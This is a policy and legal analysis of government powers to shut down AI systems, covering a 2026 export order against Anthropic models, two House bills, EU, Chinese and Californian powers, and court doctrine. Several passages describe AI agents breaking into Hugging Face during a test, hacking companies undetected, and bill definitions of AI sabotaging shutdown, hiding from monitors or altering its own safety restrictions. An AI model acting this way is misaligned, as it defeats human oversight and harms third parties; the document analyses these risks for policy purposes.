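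Lutnick still imposed a licence requirement on two new models. This did not breach the order, because its disclaimer applies only to the section it appears in, and another clause preserves the authority agencies already have by law. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so a company cannot sue under it. The 60 days had barely begun when Anthropic released Fable 5, so there was no voluntary process for it to follow.

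The order and the letter together make the arrangement less voluntary than it looks. Kessler told the House in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the route in the executive order. By then, OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that this release came on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relented towards Anthropic. A developer that complies with such a request receives no formal order, so it has little to challenge in court.

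### Other laws a government could borrow

Export law can bar foreigners from using a model, but officials would need another power to make an American company stop running it. The June order led to a worldwide shutdown only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. If developers begin checking nationality, the same order would leave a model available to every American. It would also have done little against the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face in July, because that prototype had no customers.

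The **International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA)** lets the president block transactions in property in which foreigners have an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Sanctions on Russia under the act already cover some cloud services, as Harvard Law Review notes, so it may suit hosted models better than export law does. But a threat that arises wholly inside an American laboratory would not qualify. The act also protects "informational materials" from these restrictions, which might include a model's answers, and the Supreme Court has already held that the act's general wording does not authorize tariffs.

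Section 4817 forbids Commerce to use its emerging-technology power on anything that IEEPA exempts, including informational materials. Harvard Law Review's view that export regulations lack this limit is therefore not quite true of the June order. Legion had argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. If a court agreed, Lutnick could not rely on his second provision either.

Congress passed the **Defense Production Act** in 1950, during the Korean War, to secure supplies for national defence. The president can require companies to put defence contracts first and can allocate materials, services and facilities. He might direct a cloud provider to give its chips to defence work, which would displace a dangerous model from those machines. But the model's developer could move it to others, and a court might object to the government using a law meant to secure production to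 prevent it. The act's power to demand information is more promising. In 2023, President Biden used it to make developers report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the requirement in January 2025. A similar demand during an incident could help officials identify the system responsible.

Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close wire communication facilities, or have the government take them over, after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. For radio stations, a lesser national emergency is enough. Data centres depend mainly on cables, so officials would usually have to meet the stricter condition for wires. Cutting a site's connections could keep an escaped agent from reaching its targets, but it would interrupt everyone else who used them, and the agent could keep running inside the site. It is also uncertain whether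 a data centre counts as a communication facility. Congress wrote the section in 1934 and extended it to wires in 1942, when closing a facility meant shutting down a telephone exchange rather than a computer.

### The order against the five tests

The June order partly meets the test of legal basis. A rule already in force specified who held the power and allowed its use by letter, so Anthropic could tell that the order was not merely a demand. But the rule's trigger concerned foreign military intelligence, while the publicly known event was a jailbreak that anyone could use. It was also doubtful whether the government had the power to stop remote use. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* explains that the 2018 act, unlike earlier export-control statutes, does not expire. Congress therefore has no deadline for resolving these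 doubts.

The government has not shown that it acted competently. It had access to experts. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models, and intelligence agencies may have known things about foreign attackers that Anthropic did not. Kessler insisted that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the Center's job. But according to Anthropic, the Center's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with an emergency, unless the government had evidence of some other danger.

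Accountability was weak. The public learned of the order from Anthropic and the press, and no court reviewed it. The four House members asked good questions, including who would decide whether to restore access and on what criteria, but they could not suspend the order while they waited for answers. Kessler did have to defend it at a public hearing, where he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. The source of the alarm matters because Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it.

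The order is weakest on proportionality. Its best defence is that officials learned of a jailbreak three days after release and could not yet tell how serious it was. That might have justified suspending Fable 5 for a few days while experts tested the technique. It does not justify an order without an end date, or the inclusion of Mythos 5, which was available only to trusted organisations and did not depend on the safeguards that Amazon had defeated. If Anthropic's tests were right, the order also had almost no benefit, because an attacker could get the same help from at least eight other models.

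The government had narrower options. Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* proposes that the government disclose such a flaw in confidence, give the developer a fixed period to repair it, and escalate only if the repair fails. According to Sacks, officials had tried something like this and Amodei had refused. Even then, officials could have restricted Fable 5 alone, or begun with the arrangement they reached on 26 June, under which vetted organisations kept Mythos 5.

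An order that takes effect at once and carries criminal penalties leaves few options for a company that cannot identify its users. Officials might still answer that they never ordered a worldwide shutdown and that Anthropic chose one, and *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that withdrawing the models from everyone may also have served a political purpose. But officials could have asked beforehand whether Anthropic had any other way to comply, and they should count American customers' losses among the order's harms.

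The order's authorisation is weakest over the foreigners it deliberately targeted. Lutnick named them as the people to exclude, but they elect neither the Congress that delegated this power nor the president whose officials used it. British hospitals and researchers were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable, according to Maldonado, and the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing for dangers. A government has no general duty to supply foreigners with its country's technology, but these users had arranged their work around a publicly sold product and had no warning, hearing or appeal. Some European lawmakers concluded that the European Union needed its own AI. Maldonado expects other buyers to consider Chinese open-weight models, which no American official could withdraw even if one proved dangerous.

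## Writing a dedicated shutdown power into law

The June order persuaded some members of Congress that the government needs a power designed for shutting down AI systems. In an article promoting his own bill, Lieu complained that the government had improvised with a "blunt trade instrument" that gave officials no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. A dedicated law can specify in advance what triggers an intervention, which measures officials may take and how their decisions can be appealed. It can also give officials a power that is broader than the trade power they used and harder to challenge.

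House members introduced two such bills on 23 July 2026. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which deals only with shutdowns. The FRONTIER Act, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is a broader bill on testing and reporting that includes a section on emergency orders. Congress had passed neither by early December. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

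The table sets the two bills beside the June order and the European Union's AI Act, which is already in force.

| | June 2026 export order | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | One of four kinds of incident "has occurred" | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | The Commission considers the measure necessary and appropriate |
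| Who orders | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting an under secretary | European Commission |
| Court approval first | No | No | No | No |
| Does a challenge stay the order? | Not automatically | Not automatically | Not automatically, and courts can rarely touch the first 45 days | Not automatically |
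| How long it lasts | "Until further notice" | No limit | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No limit |
| Largest penalty | Civil and criminal penalties | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, and prison for wilful violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All four let an official act before a judge has seen the evidence. The exception among recent American proposals is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October 2026. It would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

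### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers to be able to stop their systems and would let the government order them to do so. The first provision fills a gap. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, points out in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* that no law guarantees the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

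The bill covers a company only if its system took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at current American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, for example through a hosted service, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Both thresholds leave gaps. If cloud prices halve, a developer can use twice as much computing power before the bill applies. A new company with a very capable model and few customers would be exempt until its revenue reached the threshold, as would anyone who ran a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

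These figures are only a starting point, because the Secretary would have to revise both definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year. The bill lists factors to consider, including the burden on small businesses and how a developer makes its weights available. Regular revisions are useful in a fast-moving field, but they would let the official who issues shutdown orders also decide who can receive one.

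A covered company would have to be able to stop a model from producing answers, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use (including ones the Secretary identifies), and shut the system down completely. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring less drastic measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version.

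The power to give orders depends on a "covered incident", of which there are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by a system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
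- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

Only the second kind requires a minimum level of harm. A coding agent that switched off a logging tool to finish its work faster might meet both of the last two definitions, even if nobody lost anything. The bill's only safeguard against a full shutdown over a trivial incident is its requirement that the Secretary's response be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident".

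The Secretary must also determine that the incident "has occurred". This requirement is a minor obstacle in cases of loss of control, since a system can conceal something or disobey long before it hurts anyone, but it is a serious one for other failures. Officials who learned that criminals were about to use a jailbroken model against a power grid would have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million of damage. They also could not stop a developer that was about to publish a dangerous model's weights. The bill does not cover a company that abuses its own model, because the model would be doing what its developer and operator intended.

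Under the bill, the Secretary could require companies to have a graduated set of responses that applies when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident, but could not order a company to use any of them until an incident had happened. Adding credible risk as a trigger for the mildest measures, such as throttling, would let the Secretary order them before an incident without permitting a shutdown on suspicion.

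The June order shows how much the bill's text differs from the case Lieu made for it. The order followed a jailbreak, and no model had escaped, hidden anything or caused measurable damage. None of the bill's four definitions fits those facts, so the Secretary of Homeland Security could not have acted under the bill. The bill also would not have stopped the Secretary of Commerce from using export law as he did, because it doesn't make its own process the only route to a shutdown.

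All four definitions exclude events that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to find a system's flaws, which the bill requires to take place in a controlled environment. The exclusion is sensible because developers should not hesitate to provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory for fear of a shutdown order. But the attack on Hugging Face began in a structured test, and OpenAI could argue that its agents were still taking that test when they broke in. The government would reply that another company's servers are not a controlled environment. That is the better reading of the red-teaming definition, but it does not settle what "other structured testing" means.

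The timing probably explains the problem. According to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026), the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and the sponsors later cited the attack as an example of what the bill was for. The sponsors could fix the text by limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

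The reporting deadline has a similar weakness. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, six days after it had shut down the last version of the prototype. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours.

### Challenging an order that has no end date

A company that received an order under the Kill Switch Act would have to carry it out as soon as practicable. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users how the order affected them and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then verify compliance, by inspection if necessary.

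The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal, so the company would know the result within a week of receiving the order. Treating silence as a refusal would prevent officials from stalling, but it would also let them refuse without giving reasons, which would leave a court less to review.

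The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order. The bill does not appear to require it to wait for the Secretary's answer. The court could probably suspend the order under its ordinary rules, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling and no standard of proof. The bill gives only the company under the order the right to challenge it, so a customer like Legion LegalTech would need another legal route.

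If nobody challenged the order, or the court upheld it, the order would continue indefinitely. The bill has no expiry date for orders, no duty to lift one when the danger has passed, and no end date for the power itself. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline. On duration, Lieu and Moran's bill is no better than Lutnick's letter and weaker than the National Emergencies Act, which requires yearly renewal.

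### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has more careful rules for ending an order. As introduced, it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model, in whole or in part. Covering internal use matters because some dangerous models, like July's prototype, have no customers. The bill applies to any developer, whatever its revenue, that has trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer defy it, which might include a cloud provider.

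The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the control of a developer or user.

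These thresholds are much higher than those in the Kill Switch Act, but the word "imminent" may limit the power less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must be present or impending, but the harm could be years away. Read literally, this definition would let the Secretary act as soon as a model had a sufficiently dangerous capability. A court might give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by requiring that the harm be likely to occur before ordinary procedures could prevent it.

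The definition also affects Anthropic's defence that rival models could do what Fable 5 did. The bill excludes information that people can already get from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model), so a comparison with other AI models would not fit that exclusion. The comparison might still help Anthropic, because the weapons clause covers only assistance that is "not publicly available". A company could argue that anything a rival's public model will do is publicly available, though the bill leaves this unclear.

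An order would come in two stages. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there was no time for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the government would have to hand over the information it had relied on and prove its case. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts.

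A final order would need a written finding with facts and reasons. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. Congress would receive a copy within three days. These rules would provide much of the record of reasons that a later reviewer needs. But the Secretary would make every decision, including renewals, without a vote in Congress, however long the order lasted.

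Judicial review would also come late. Before a final order, a judge could hear only a claim that the power, or the Secretary's authority under the act, was unconstitutional. A company that thought a particular order was punishment for its political speech might have to wait more than a month to argue that in court. The June order lasted 18 days, so under this bill too, officials could have imposed and lifted it before any judge considered whether the evidence supported it. After a final order, a federal trial court in Washington would have ten days to set a schedule and could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

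In return, developers would get a protection that the Kill Switch Act lacks. Only the emergency section would let a federal official, including the president, restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue if an official tried to use another law. An administration might avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as the one cited in Lutnick's letter, diversion to foreign military intelligence. The developer would then have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive.

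### What $20 million a day would achieve

A shutdown order is only useful if the company obeys it. Defying an order under the Kill Switch Act would cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion over 92 days:

$17 billion ÷ 92 ≈ $185 million a day

$20 million ÷ $185 million ≈ 11%

If an order stopped more than about 11% of Anthropic's sales, the company would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in penalties for refusing. The penalty could therefore be enough to make it withdraw a minor product but would be too small, on its own, to enforce a full shutdown. Revenue overstates the loss because a company saves running costs when a model is off. If those savings came to 40% of the lost revenue, the break-even point would rise from 11% to 18%.

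The same sum would be ruinous for a smaller company. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the bill's threshold, earns about $1.4 million a day, so one day's penalty could take two weeks' revenue. The Secretary could charge less, but it is hard to set a fixed maximum for companies that differ so much in size. The EU avoids this problem by capping the fine at 3% of annual turnover, which is about 11 days' revenue for any large company. Anthropic would have to defy an order under the Kill Switch Act for about 100 days to owe as much.

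A company would have reasons besides the civil penalty to obey a shutdown order. The Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order, and executives who then disobeyed the court could go to prison for contempt. Large customers would probably stop using a model that the government had declared dangerous. But the civil penalty would come only after notice and a hearing, and a company racing to finish a valuable project might accept it as a cost.

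The FRONTIER Act's civil penalty is lower still, at $10 million per violation per day, or about 5% of Anthropic's daily revenue. Its criminal penalty is probably the stronger deterrent because it would apply to individuals. Anyone who wilfully broke an emergency order, or directed someone else to, could face ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. But fear of prosecution may also lead an executive to obey a plainly unlawful order, especially as the bill would not let a defendant in a civil enforcement case reopen the question of whether a final order was valid.

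### From emergency orders to licences and bans

Newer bills rely less on emergencies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that were before Congress or in draft on 4 December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models, and each would let the government block dangerous ones.

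The SAFE AI Act was the least settled of the three. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, announced an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). By early December they had turned it into a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

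Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider this close to what the Trump administration already does informally. If officials do nothing, a model stays available under an emergency power but unavailable under a licensing law. Licensing therefore suits dangers that an evaluator can find before release and that nobody can undo afterwards, such as the publication of dangerous weights. However, it also lets a slow or hostile regulator stop a company without issuing an order that a court could review. A licence required only for release would also miss models that a developer uses only internally.

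Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar would go further and have Congress make the decision itself. According to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, their bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

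A ban would have strong authorisation, because elected representatives would have voted on the restriction itself, and it would deal with a lasting danger through ordinary law. But somebody would still have to decide whether the ban covered a particular system. Researchers disagree about what superintelligence is and how to recognise it in advance, so the new department would have about as much discretion as a secretary with an emergency power, and its decisions would have no built-in expiry.

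### California's route to a shutdown power

California began debating AI shutdowns before Congress did. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut those models down fully. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly under the bill, so the state's attorney general would have had to ask a court for one.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Michigan Public (2024) reports that he thought its "stringent" requirements could burden leading AI companies and that it focused too much on the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as disruptive. He still thought a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if it rested on evidence, according to Legal Dive. A state report on AI policy in June 2025 avoided a mandatory kill switch, according to Slashdot's *California AI Policy Report Warns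 of Irreversible Harms*. The law that followed, SB 53, focused on transparency.

The attacks of summer 2026 changed Newsom's position. On 18 September he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cited AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. The order gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on a kill switch for frontier models, which an independent organisation would continually check. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

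The agency's report, written with four outside experts, goes further than SB 1047. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that developers have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It also proposes a power to cap the use of AI to design its successors.

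Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) explains that the state's power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. The report also proposes that companies report critical incidents within 48 hours rather than 15 days. Letting the developer act first uses its knowledge and limits the state to cases in which the developer's judgement has become suspect. But the power would not apply if a company hadn't noticed the problem, as OpenAI hadn't for most of July. A better trigger would include failure to act within a set time after the state had warned the company.

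None of this is law yet. California's legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them to enact "real shutdown authority".

### State orders and federal law

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle lawyers call preemption. Whether California can keep a shutdown power therefore depends partly on what Congress passes. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models while overriding state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies asked instead for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

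The July version of the FRONTIER Act took a middle course by barring states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) says the provision targeted laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315.

Shutdown orders are not among the three areas, and the clause that makes the emergency section the exclusive route binds only federal officials, so California could have argued that its proposed power survived. But the state would have lost the audits and incident reports it needs to use that power responsibly. And if the Secretary of Commerce had examined a model and lifted an order, a court could well have held that California could not then impose the same restriction.

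By December the politics had shifted, and according to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three leading bills, including the revised FRONTIER Act, would preempt stronger state laws. States would still face the Constitution's limits on interfering with national commerce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on how farmers in other states raise pigs for sale in California, holding that a state law is not invalid merely because it has effects outside the state. A shutdown order would be a harder test of that principle, because the pig farmers could still sell elsewhere, but a model switched off at its source would be unavailable to everyone.

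California has practical reasons for wanting the power. By Newsom's count, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state, so its officials can reach the people who control the models. The state could also shut down a model if the federal government were abusing it or refusing to act. California's claim is weaker on authorisation, because its officials would be deciding for users in Texas and Germany who cannot vote in California.

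Letting several holders of the power each act alone also makes an unjustified order more likely. If five states had the power and each had a 2% chance of issuing an unjustified order in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be nearly 10%. Congress could reduce that risk while keeping states as a safeguard, for example by letting a state impose a short suspension that lapses unless a federal court extends it.

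### Standing powers in Europe and China

The EU's approach depends less on emergencies than the American bills do, except for the licensing and ban proposals. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, or restrict its availability. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request. Its powers to enforce these rules took effect in August 2026.

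Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a model's risks only when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk to the EU. Withdrawing a model is a more severe measure, but the article requires only that it be necessary and appropriate, although EU law also imposes a general duty of proportionality. The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first and can make the provider's promises binding instead of ordering a withdrawal. The settlement that ended the June dispute took a similar form, but Anthropic had to negotiate it after its models were offline.

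The power is better suited to regulating products than to responding to incidents. It applies to models on the European market, so it would have done little about a research prototype inside an American laboratory. A withdrawal would also leave the model running elsewhere, which limits its value against an escaped agent. But because the withdrawal is limited to Europe, most of the people who lose access live under institutions they can vote for. That was not true of the June order and would not be true of a Californian one.

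China could use its general powers against an AI system without a new shutdown law. Its 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators order a provider to suspend its service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. The Cybersecurity Law lets the State Council, China's cabinet, approve temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular area to deal with a major public-security incident. China also added AI security to its national emergency planning in 2025, so the officials who already handle other disasters would handle an AI accident under the same procedures.

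Under this arrangement, unlike under the American bills, officials would not have to work out during an attack which agency was in charge. But its triggers are much looser, since "serious circumstances" can describe politically unwelcome answers as easily as a loss of control. A provider can contest an order in court, but Chinese courts answer to the same party leadership as the regulators.

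## Giving courts the decision or the review

Unlike China's judges, American federal judges are independent of the government. They hold office for life, so a president cannot remove one for an unwelcome ruling. Their independence makes them a natural choice for a role in a shutdown, but they could fill several quite different roles.

A judge could approve an order before it takes effect, as with a search warrant, which is roughly how Anthropic's draft bill would work. Officials would still choose when to seek a shutdown, and the judge could only allow or refuse it. Under the two House bills, a judge would instead review an order already in force, so officials could act quickly but the company would bear the losses until the court ruled. A court can also order a shutdown itself, at the request of a state, a regulator or someone the system has injured. The court then holds the authority to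 intervene, and it can act even if the national government would rather leave the model running.

### Persuading a court to stop a system

A trial can take years, so anyone who wants a court to stop a dangerous model will ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case ends. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the applicant must show four things:

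- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of hardships favours it;
- the order is in the public interest.

A federal judge can also issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if necessary. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once.

To win a case, the applicant needs a legal claim, such as negligence or breach of a statute, but a developer may not be breaking any law by running a model that has not yet hurt anyone. The applicant must also have standing, a personal stake in the dispute. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared government surveillance lacked standing because the harm they feared was not "certainly impending". A potential victim of a future AI-run attack could fail for the same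 reason.

Death is irreparable. Lost money usually isn't, because a court can award damages later, unless the loss would destroy a business. The requirement that the harm be likely is harder to meet. In *Winter*, where environmental groups sued over the effect of naval sonar on whales, the Court held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm was not enough. In the earlier example of a $10 billion attack, a $200 million shutdown that averted half the damage was worth ordering if the probability of the attack was above 4%. A judge who took "likely" to mean more likely than not would refuse to order the shutdown even if that probability was 40%.

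Applicants will also struggle to get evidence, because the developer has most of it. Hugging Face could not have named OpenAI as a defendant until 20 July, and by then OpenAI was already stopping the tests. A developer could argue that an injunction would achieve nothing because attackers could switch to a rival's model.

A private applicant for an injunction must normally offer security to cover the other side's losses if the injunction proves wrongful. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $185 million a day, stopping all its sales for 14 days would cost it roughly $2.6 billion. A judge can require much less, and the federal government does not have to offer security, so it is a more practical applicant than a victim.

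Judges may accept weaker evidence when the feared harm is enormous. In March 1979 the US government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The judge granted an injunction that month, reasoning that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear annihilation. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper printed similar information. A court order blocking the publication of a model's weights could likewise become pointless if another developer released an equivalent model.

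Legislators can make an injunction easier to get. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must apply the ordinary test for an injunction even when a federal agency requests one, unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. A law that relies on courts to order shutdowns should therefore specify how probable and how severe the harm must be. Otherwise judges will apply the ordinary test, which rules out most precautions against unlikely catastrophes.

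### How far a president can go

Courts reviewing a presidential shutdown order would start with *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute allowed the takeover, and Congress had rejected such a power in 1947. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, less than eight weeks after he issued the order.

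Later courts have relied mainly on a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done. His three categories would apply to AI as follows.

| What Congress has done | The president's position | A shutdown order in this category |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the act, expressly or by implication | Strongest, because he has Congress's powers as well as his own | The FRONTIER Act has become law, and he has the Commerce Secretary issue an order that meets its conditions |
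| Neither granted nor denied the power | Uncertain, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" | No statute applies, and he orders an American developer to stop an agent that is attacking hospitals |
| Forbidden the act, expressly or by implication | Weakest, because he has only the powers that Congress cannot take away | The FRONTIER Act has become law, and he ignores its procedure and bans a model by proclamation |

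An order without a statute behind it would probably fall in the middle category today. Congress has debated shutdown powers without rejecting them, and Senator Paul's objection to one bill in September was not a decision by Congress. Jackson thought such cases would depend more on "the imperatives of events" than on legal theory. A president who ordered a three-day shutdown to stop an active attack would therefore have a much better case than one who withdrew a model indefinitely.

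Officials can avoid much of this argument by citing a statute, as Lutnick did in June. The dispute is then about what the statute allows. Under the major questions doctrine, courts will not find a power over matters of vast economic and political significance in a statute unless Congress granted it clearly.

*Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) raised the question of whether the major questions doctrine applies to emergency laws. President Trump had imposed tariffs under IEEPA, which lets a president "regulate" importation during an emergency. On 20 February the Supreme Court held, six to three, that this wording does not authorise tariffs. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) explains that the six disagreed about why. Chief Justice Roberts and two others relied on the doctrine and refused to make an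 exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The main dissent would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs.

The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) argues that the doctrine now looks weaker because the Court split. A company challenging a borrowed shutdown power would do better to start with the words of the statute, which persuaded all six justices in the majority. The doctrine could still help if officials claimed a very broad power. Eighteen days without two models may not be a major question, but the theory that every remote use of a model is an export would put the whole industry under the Commerce Department's control.

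The ruling also came late, after the government had collected more than $200 billion in tariffs, according to The Regulatory Review. Although the government can refund a tariff, it cannot restore the months a company spent without a product to sell.

### Hearings, compensation and speech

Even when Congress has authorised a shutdown order, the Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take a company's liberty or property without due process. To decide what process is due, courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far more procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest in avoiding that procedure. Officials must normally hold a hearing before they act, but in an emergency they can act first. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize 47 barrels of poultry that city inspectors thought were rotten and leave the owner to sue afterwards.

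Without an emergency, officials need to do more before they act. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have notified Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply before listing it as a Chinese military company. The court still left the listing in place while the Pentagon corrected its procedure. An AI developer could likewise prove that officials had denied it a hearing and still not get its model back. Foreign users outside the United States would be worse off because they generally cannot claim constitutional protection.

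The same amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. If officials took custody of a model's weights and ran the model themselves, the developer would have a strong claim to compensation. The government took over coal mines in 1943 to keep them working, and it had to compensate a mining company for doing so. The developer's claim would be weaker if the government only shut the model down temporarily. Courts consider how much the owner lost, what it could reasonably have expected when it invested, and the character of the government's action. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

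The government may also owe nothing if it destroys property to avert a greater danger, as in Locke's example of the house pulled down to stop a fire. The Supreme Court applied that principle in 1952 to oil depots in Manila that the US Army had destroyed to keep them from the Japanese. Customers such as Legion would have an even weaker claim than the developer, since courts do not usually treat the loss of a contract as a taking when the order was against the supplier. Congress could still choose to pay for mistaken shutdowns. Officials would then weigh the cost of an order more carefully, but they might also hesitate in a real emergency.

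Courts have not settled whether running a model is protected speech. Publishing a model's weights is the activity most like publishing a book. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A model's answers are harder to classify, since nobody at the company wrote them. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The developer's best argument may be that its users have a right to receive information. Running an agent inside a laboratory looks more like conduct than speech.

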